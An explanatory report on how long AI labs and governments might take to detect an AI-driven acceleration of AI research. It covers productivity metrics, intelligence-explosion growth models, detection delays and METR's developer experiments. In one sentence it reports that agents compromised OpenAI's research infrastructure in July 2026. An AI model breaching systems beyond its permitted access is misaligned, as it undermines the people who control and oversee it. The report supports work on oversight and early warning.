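# How quickly AI labs could detect a sharp acceleration of AI research

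## What is being measured and where the delay arises

AI companies use their own systems for a growing share of the research behind the next ones. If that made research much faster, nobody would know immediately. Researchers would first have to finish their projects and train models using the results, and then someone would have to test the models and work out why the scores had gone up. Detection latency is the time between a rise in research speed and the moment a decision-maker, such as a company's leadership or a government, has a finding to act on.

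The delay matters mainly because AI might speed up research a lot. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term "intelligence explosion" for a rapid takeoff in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. AI systems would add to the effective research workforce, which would build better AI systems, which would add to the workforce again. This loop could stall because good ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs take a long time however capable the researchers are. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains so far are too small to cause a takeoff, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

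Outsiders might notice an acceleration late. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. The participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible, and the report describes how an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside companies, with little visible effect until the companies deployed the resulting systems in the outside world.

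### From an idea to a released model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its day, begins as many separate ideas, such as a cleaner dataset, a change to the algorithm, or a more efficient way to use the chips. Researchers try each idea in small experiments. The ideas that hold up go into a large training run, which can take three months or more. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. The lab then tests the model, and its own researchers often start using it in their work before the lab releases it to the public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the whole effort as getting new improvements into a core model, and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the rest.

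AI now takes part in every step, though very unevenly, and it does least in choosing what to work on. Models can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, but in August 2026 high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's coding agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) produced.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a speed-up of about 3-fold from the best model of May 2025 and about 52-fold from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

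During training runs, agents watch for failures and fix them. Several OpenAI teams hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where an employee of a frontier lab spoke about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning. Models also grade other models' answers on a massive scale. A lab's staff get a new model before any customer does, and it can start work on its successor as soon as they have it.

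### Share, uplift and pace

People put numbers on all this, and the numbers often measure different things.

The share of work done by AI is the easiest quantity to measure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a broader measure, the share of research and development work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A large share does not necessarily mean a large benefit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of low-value code.

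Uplift is how much more research work people get done with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The pace of progress is how fast a lab's AI capabilities improve overall, compared with an earlier period. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported that this pace had roughly doubled at Anthropic in a year. The estimate came from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

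Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, shows how far apart these numbers can lie at one lab in one quarter. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, according to a standard formula from economics:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

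Here β is the fraction of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, and AI gives no help with the other work, then eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, an uplift of about 2.8. This changes little if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the formula assumes, but it depends on what a line of code is worth. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, and helps less with the code that matters most, the uplift drops to around 2.

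To convert uplift into pace, Kwa borrows another rule of thumb, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of only 1.8, so the same change at the same company can be reported as 8, 2.8 or 1.8, depending on which quantity is measured.

The last conversion, from uplift to pace, is the least certain. Under the rule Kwa uses, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research guesses about 5 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic has said that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood Research interprets this as about 40 and does not believe it. Because these estimates differ so widely, even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the pace uncertain.

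The pace of research can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more chips, more staff or one very good human idea. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of the Anthropic case. METR concludes that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A lab may need to determine both how fast research is moving and why before it can apply its warning threshold (the level of acceleration at which it has said it will treat the risk differently).

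### How a lab measures pace

The usual measure of AI progress is a capability index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Combining them allows models to be compared over time, because any one benchmark stops showing differences between models once they score near its maximum. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

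An analyst plots the scores against time and fits a line. The slope is the pace, and a breakpoint is the date at which the slope changes. The estimated acceleration depends heavily on where the analyst puts the breakpoint. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's figures, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the breakpoint is at the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The factor is 4.28 if the breakpoint is at the next model, Opus 4.6. METR's later estimate varies less but is still uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AECI scores growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

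Labs could also track efficiency directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting each year how much less computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. A research advance that gives the same capability for less computing power is called a compute multiplier. An advance that halves the computing power needed has a multiplier of 2.

All of these are lagging indicators, which move only after faster research has produced better models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, lists as one limitation that the slope reflects the work that went into a model but not what that model will contribute later. The share of research work done by AI is a leading indicator, which moves before the pace of research does.

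Toner and colleagues use the terms nearly the other way round, calling benchmarks leading indicators and company usage data trailing ones, because they want to know when AI will take over research tasks. Tests of what models can do give the first sign of that, since capability comes before adoption. Adoption is the earlier sign when the aim is to detect a speed-up in progress.

Leading indicators respond quickly, but they measure things such as the amount of agent work rather than the pace of research progress. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from a ratio below one before June. OpenAI cautioned when it published the figure that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with such metrics.

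### The chain of delays

Detection latency starts at the onset, the date at which the acceleration began. Analysts can usually only estimate that date afterwards, and a gradual rise may not have a clear one; Chan and colleagues concede that pinning down an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky and leave it to future work. From there the latency is a sum of five delays:

1. *Until the effect shows in something measurable.* For usage logs this may take days. For model scores it takes months, because the new ideas have to go through a training run.
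2. *Until enough data exist.* One high score may be a fluke. How long the wait lasts depends on how often new models appear and on the cadence of measurement, meaning how often the lab measures, analyses and reports.
3. *Until analysts identify the cause.* They have to separate AI's contribution from that of chips, staff and luck.
4. *Until they report the finding.* Someone writes it up, colleagues check it, and lawyers or security staff may take parts out. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
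5. *Until someone decides.* A person with authority has to accept that the finding is solid and calls for a response.

Take an invented lab where research doubles in speed overnight, on 1 February 2027.

| Date | What happens | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Research speed doubles | |
| 15 July 2027 | The first model to benefit gets an unusually high score | 164 |
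| 15 October 2027 | Two more models have scored above the old trend | 92 |
| 30 November 2027 | Analysts conclude that AI is the main cause | 46 |
| 20 December 2027 | The leadership receives the report | 20 |
| 10 January 2028 | The leadership accepts that it must respond | 21 |

The delays add up to 343 days. In that time, a lab working at double speed does work that would have taken nearly two years at its old speed, and more if its speed is still rising. Almost half of the delay comes before the first unusual score.

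This lab did the steps one after another, but a real lab could overlap them. The analysts could have started investigating the cause in July, when the first score came in, and finished while they waited for the other two models. The 46 days of investigation would then have fallen within the 92 days of waiting, and the leadership would have decided on 25 November. METR did roughly this at Anthropic, studying both the pace and its causes within the same eleven weeks. The sum of the separate delays is therefore an upper bound on the latency.

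### Warnings and records

A finding, however accurate, is a warning only if it arrives early enough for the lab to complete its response. Suppose the invented lab needs 120 days to tighten its security and has to finish by 1 April 2028, when it will have a model dangerous enough to need the extra protection. If the leadership decides on 25 November 2027 to start, the work is done on 24 March, eight days early. If it makes the same decision from the same evidence on 10 January 2028, the work runs until 9 May, 38 days late.

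The tolerable delay therefore depends on the response. Some responses are quick. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and would come too late if preparations began only once the capabilities had arrived. Even if a lab's engineers and a legislature learn of a finding on the same day, it may be early enough for the engineers to act but too late for the legislature.

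The same can hold for a single judgement about one set of models. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back at the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from them were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This judgement came 113 days late as news about the threshold, but it may have been in time to warn about more dangerous models still to come.

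## How much progress passes during a delay

At the hypothetical lab, research speed doubled once and then held steady. More progress passes during a delay if each speedup helps produce the next, because the pace keeps rising while analysts collect data and write up their results. By the time the leadership reads that research is going twice as fast, it may be going three or five times as fast.

### A model of the feedback loop

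Chan and colleagues set out a simple growth model in the supplement to their paper. It tracks software quality, A, which covers whatever makes AI better without more chips, such as algorithms and data. How fast A grows depends on the amount of research labour, E, and on the quality already reached:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much research speeds up when labour is added, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

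If AI does all the research, E rises in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportion when the AI researchers become more capable rather than more numerous, and they call that assumption potentially questionable. (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of gain separately.) With E proportional to A, the equation becomes:

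growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The pace of software progress is the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β, called r, is the returns to research effort. The pace rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Reaching ten times today's pace takes about 8.5 doublings. To be safe, they add up the time for nine doublings and get about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

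### The pace when the finding arrives

Chan and colleagues stop at the tenfold figure and have not themselves extended their model to detection.

If each doubling takes 76.3% as long as the one before, even an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time, 4.5/(1 − 0.763), which is 19 months. The pace t months after onset, as a multiple of the pace at onset, is then:

speed-up = 1/(1 − t/19)

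The pace doubles at about 9.5 months and reaches ten times its initial level at about 17.1 months, only 7.6 months later. The formula gives an infinite pace at 19 months, which is impossible, so it is useful only well before then.

Suppose a lab's warning threshold is a doubled pace of progress, and the finding arrives d months after the lab passes it. By then the pace is 2/(1 − 2d/19) times the old pace, which is 2.2 times after one month, 2.9 times after three months and 5.4 times after six. During those six months the lab makes about 19 months' worth of progress at the old pace, and software quality rises about 13-fold. The invented lab took 343 days (about 11 months) to respond, longer than the 9.5 months between the doubled pace and the point where the formula breaks down.

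Research speeds up much less during the delay if a lab watches for a lower threshold. If the threshold is m times the old pace and the delay is d months, the pace when the lab learns of the crossing is m/(1 − m × d/19) times the old pace. With a three-month delay, a lab watching for a 1.5-fold pace learns of it when the pace is about 2 times the old one, but a lab watching for a threefold pace learns of it at 5.7 times.

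These figures shift with the inputs:

- *The first doubling.* An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), settled on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency. That would stretch every interval by a third. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time at the steady pace before onset, the limit comes at 16.6 months, and a finding six months late meets a pace of about 7.
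- *The exponent λ.* A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Many versions of this model cap λ at 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the pace takes 12.8 months to double, and a finding six months late meets 3.8.

A capability index tracks the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as software. Forethought, a research organisation, assumes in its model that each supplies half of recent progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace doubles only when the pace of software progress has tripled. In the formula that happens at 12.7 months, so a lab that watches only the overall pace must wait another three months for a doubling it can detect.

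### If the acceleration holds steady or fades

The pace might also double once and stay there, for instance because AI takes over coding and then improves little at everything else. If a lab learns of this six months late, 12 months' worth of progress at the earlier pace has already passed. That delay matters, but the finding is still accurate, so the lab's response fits the current situation. A steady speed-up can still be dangerous if it is large. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a constant tenfold pace would bring a decade of human-only progress every year.

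If r is below 1, the pace falls back after the initial jump. This is a serious possibility, and the researchers whose estimates underlie Chan and colleagues' figures have raised it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared software progress with the number of published papers in three fields of AI. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The figures from their second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power, imply an r of about 0.96.

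None of these estimates accounts for computing power staying fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of what labs spend on research. Under a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, holding compute fixed cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The same adjustment lowers λ from 1.40 to 0.47 and r to 0.46.

Suppose software quality is doubling every 4.5 months when the pace doubles overnight, and r is 0.46 after the jump. The pace falls to 1.3 times its old level after three months and returns to its old level after six.

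| After the pace has doubled | Pace 3 months later | Pace 6 months later | Progress in those 6 months, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps accelerating (r = 1.39) | 2.9 | 5.4 | 19 |
| It holds steady | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12 |
| It fades (r = 0.46) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 8 |

In the fading case, a lab that takes six months to detect the burst finds it after it has ended. By then, the lab has gained about two extra months of progress and has little left to respond to.

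The range within the accelerating case is just as wide. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 1.2, the pace takes about 17 months to double, and it is about 3 by the time a finding arrives six months late. If r is 1.9, the pace doubles in less than five months, and the formula breaks down before the six months are over. Both values of r are central estimates for real fields of AI research.

### Full automation from the first day

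The model assumes that AI does all the research from the start, but that progress begins at today's pace. This is odd, because replacing every researcher with AI would presumably make progress jump at once. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes such a jump. In its scenario, 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher at a company, which makes 900 times as much labour. Using surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, the paper guesses that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It then gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates further and 40% that it slows down. A lab in that position would pass double its previous pace on the first day, so any detection of the doubling would come late.

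Automation is more likely to arrive in stages. While people still do part of the work, research labour grows more slowly than software quality does, so progress speeds up gradually before the feedback reaches full strength. The 19-month period therefore has no obvious starting date, and the rough doubling that METR found at Anthropic does not mean the company is 9.5 months into it.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

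A lab whose AI workforce grows a thousandfold has no more chips for experiments than before. How much its research speeds up depends on how far extra thinking can make up for the lack of extra experiments, for example by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI labs can substitute between compute and staff, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that the labs used more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and estimated an elasticity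 of 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

But larger models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments the labs could run, rather than raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. AI progress could then explode only if better software made further improvements so much easier to find that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

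I would not put much weight on either number.

The dataset has only 27 entries, one per lab per year, and it assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took about 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1.

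The main reply to the compute objection is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper. It responds to an argument Epoch AI based on an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research worked the same way, unlimited labour with a fixed supply of chips could raise the pace of software progress to only about six times today's.

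Forethought doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research. The manufacturing data come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also cover adding workers, not making them smarter or faster. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability.

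That last point fails if only near-frontier experiments count, since those grow along with the models. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it does not rule out a milder one. Forethought thinks the pace of progress probably has a ceiling, at 30 times today's pace or higher, and puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute limits at 10–40%.

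For detection, the most important thing about a ceiling is how early it starts to slow progress. In the formula Forethought uses, ten times as much research labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast with no ceiling, 2.8 times with a ceiling of 32, and 2.4 times with a ceiling of about 6. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are 32, 10 and 4.9. A ceiling would therefore help little if a lab detected the acceleration a month or two late, but it would limit how fast progress could become if the lab detected it very late.

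### Work that has to happen in order

Even with unlimited chips, some research has to wait for other research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually over several rounds. The standard growth models leave out this limit, so in them enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time.

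Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as coordination tools improve. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, the explosion proceeds as in the standard model. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In that last case, about as much progress would pass during a delay in detection as in the steady row of the table.

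Nobody has measured how fast this limit rises. Trammell lists reasons why it might matter less for AI. Copies of one model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. Individual AI researchers could also become smarter, which would help even if adding more of them does not. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

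Ord finds a similar limit in the time each pass through the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Progress can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate for a while and then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, before software approaches its limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between a gain in capability and the resulting speed-up in research.

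In Chan and colleagues' figures, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months, less than a long training run takes, and the ninth takes about 16 days. Labs could partly work around the length of training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient algorithms to shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. The formula is therefore more believable for the climb from 1 to 2 than for the climb from 5 to 10.

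### Telling the cases apart

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's contributors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

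A lab could also cross the 15% line for a while and then drop back, and in the meantime its measurements would look like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than others, which would produce growth spurts. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency, however quickly it gets there.

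Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. Later measurements can still narrow the possibilities. Three months after a doubling, the pace in the three cases already ranges from 1.3 to 2.9. METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, is nearly as wide as that range, so a lab could not reliably determine which case it was in from a single estimate of that precision.

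## How long controlled experiments take

Model scores can show that progress has sped up, but not how much of the change is due to AI. An experiment can isolate AI's contribution. Participants list the tasks they plan to do, and researchers flip a coin for each task to decide whether AI is allowed. This makes the two groups about equally hard, so if one takes much less time, AI is very probably the reason. Comparing people who use AI with people who avoid it would be less reliable, because they may differ in skill and take on different work.

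Experiments are slow, though. METR has run two on software developers, and each time newer models had come out before it published.

### Early 2025: slower with AI

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs and adding features. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They also predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, which let the researchers correct for differences in difficulty.

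Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives the interval as 2% to 39%, which only just excludes zero. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, even though they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Lines of code would also have been a misleading measure, because developers wrote 47% more lines, relative to the predicted length of the task, when they could use AI.

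These figures are now out of date. They come from developers who knew their code very well and were using early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same developers.

The paper came out in July 2025, about five months after the first data. Claude Sonnet 4 had replaced 3.7 Sonnet in May. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on a version of SWE-bench and 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%.

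The developers' own work accounts for little of those five months. They spent roughly 490 hours on the tasks, or about 31 hours each, which is less than one full-time week. But they fitted the tasks into their normal work, and the researchers had a lot to do besides timing them. To find out why AI had slowed the developers down, the researchers labelled what they were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, by hand and to within about ten seconds.

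### Late 2025: refusing to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* on 24 February 2026 and warned in the same post that the results were unreliable.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, and a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

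The true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain stayed out of the experiment. More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, so the data excluded these tenfold differences. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people, but METR thinks developers were less willing to work without AI mainly because they now expected more from it.

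Suppose developers keep one task in five out of the experiment, and AI speeds up those tasks by a factor of 5 and the rest by a factor of 1.1. The experiment will find a speed-up of 1.1, although the geometric mean over all tasks is about 1.5. Developers keep more tasks out as AI gets better, so this design is least reliable when AI is speeding up work the most.

The time records also became less reliable, because many developers now started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. Some told METR they could no longer say how long a task had taken. If a developer runs three agents at once and in two hours finishes three tasks that would each have taken two hours by hand, timing each task separately shows no speed-up, even though the developer has done three times as much work. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the method "now unreliable".

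About six and a half months passed between the start of the experiment and publication. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) lists three Anthropic releases in that time: Sonnet 4.5 in September, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By the end of February, METR had also measured Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. METR later found that Anthropic's model scores grew faster from October 2025. The experiment began before then, so its averages may mix work from before and after the change.

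### How many tasks are enough

Experiments on small effects need a lot of data. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks in each group is:

tasks per group ≈ 16 × (spread / effect)²

A speed-up is a ratio of completion times, so the calculation uses natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. The effect is the logarithm of the speed-up, and the spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of completion time. If the spread is 1, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical task. If the typical task takes two hours, that range is 44 minutes to 5.4 hours.

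The factor of 16 comes from how certain researchers want to be. They usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. This requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the groups. The square of that standard error is 2 × spread² / n, where n is the number of tasks per group. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times (spread / effect)².

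With a spread of 1 and tasks that take an average of two hours without AI, the rule gives:

| True speed-up | Tasks per group | Total hours of work, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 480 | 1,760 |
| 1.5-fold | 97 | 320 |
| 2-fold | 33 | 100 |
| 5-fold | 6 | 14 |

The returning developers' result, 18% less time, is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, and ten people would have had to do nearly a thousand tasks to measure it properly. A dozen people could measure a fivefold speed-up in the same day by doing one task each.

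The table assumes a spread of 1, but researchers can reduce the spread. If the tasks in METR's first study were independent, the study's interval implies a spread of about 0.6 after the correction for predicted difficulty. A spread of 0.6 would cut every number in the table by about 60%.

Detecting an acceleration takes more data than these figures suggest. A single experiment measures how much AI helps now, so a lab has to compare two rounds to see whether it helps more than before, and both rounds contain noise. To detect a doubling of the speed-up between rounds, the lab needs about 67 tasks per group in each round instead of 33, which is still manageable.

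Adding more tasks to an experiment also does not show whether its result applies in other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* models a case where AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Repeats of the first experiment could then find anything from a 55% decrease in task time to a 193% increase. A lab that wants to know how AI affects its own research therefore has to test its own staff on its own kind of work.

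### Why a large effect still takes time to measure

If AI suddenly made research five times as fast, sample size would stop being the main obstacle to detecting the change in an experiment. The lab would still have to recruit participants, wait for them to finish, and analyse the results.

The group without AI works at the old speed however good AI becomes. Suppose a lab wants to know whether AI makes month-long research projects five times as fast. It gives 12 researchers one project each, and six of them work without AI. If AI does speed up the work that much, the typical project takes about six days with AI and a month without. If project lengths have a spread of 1, the slowest of the six projects without AI will take around three and a half months, and adding researchers won't shorten it. The lab could stop early and compare how many projects each group had finished, but it would then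 need more projects to be equally sure.

Experiments with shorter tasks finish sooner but cover a narrower range of work. METR asked developers in the first study to keep tasks under two hours or split up longer ones. Two-hour tasks leave out much of a research project, such as deciding what to try next or waiting for an experiment to run.

Recruiting participants gets harder as the speed-up from AI grows. A lab's leadership, unlike an outside group, could order staff to take part, but at a fivefold speed-up each person working without AI would lose 80% of their normal output during the experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) rates trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams as only moderately feasible, partly because skilled participants are expensive. It adds that differences in participants' skill make it hard to compare trials.

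A trial outside AI research shows how long it can take to measure an effect on finished research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on a trial in which the company gave Claude Code, its own coding agent, to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Six months in, these researchers had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. Claude Code may have helped people start projects but not finish them, or six months may be too short for the extra projects to become papers. The trial began in March 2026, and Anthropic published the results about nine months later, on 7 December.

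The comparison also got weaker as the trial went on. Among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. A quarter of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those who had received Claude Code. When a technology spreads that fast, people in the control group of a long experiment start using it too, which narrows the difference between the groups.

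### Faster tasks and faster progress

Even a quick and accurate experiment of this kind measures only uplift, and a lab needs further assumptions to estimate the pace of progress from it.

Speeding up one step may only lengthen the queue at the next. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records from 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers' productivity rose more than the companies' software output did. When companies used AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

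A small experiment can measure its participants' uplift correctly and still give far too high an estimate for the whole lab. If 12 people in a lab of a thousand speed up, their colleagues can still review their code promptly and there are enough chips for their extra experiments, but if all thousand speed up, they compete for the same reviewers and chips.

AI also changes which tasks people choose. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, published by METR in May 2026, distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate set of charts in an hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is a 20-fold speed-up on the task, but if she would never have made the charts without AI, she has not saved 19 hours, and the charts may be worth very little. Fixing the list of tasks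 in advance avoids some of this confusion, but it also leaves out valuable work that people take on only because AI has made it quick.

### Faster designs in 2026

In its February 2026 post, METR listed several ways to fix its experiment. One was to run shorter, more intense sessions, possibly for higher pay. Another was to assign AI by person instead of by task, so that participants couldn't hold back individual tasks. That design would drive away even more people who dislike working without AI, and it has less statistical power. METR also considered giving everyone the same task.

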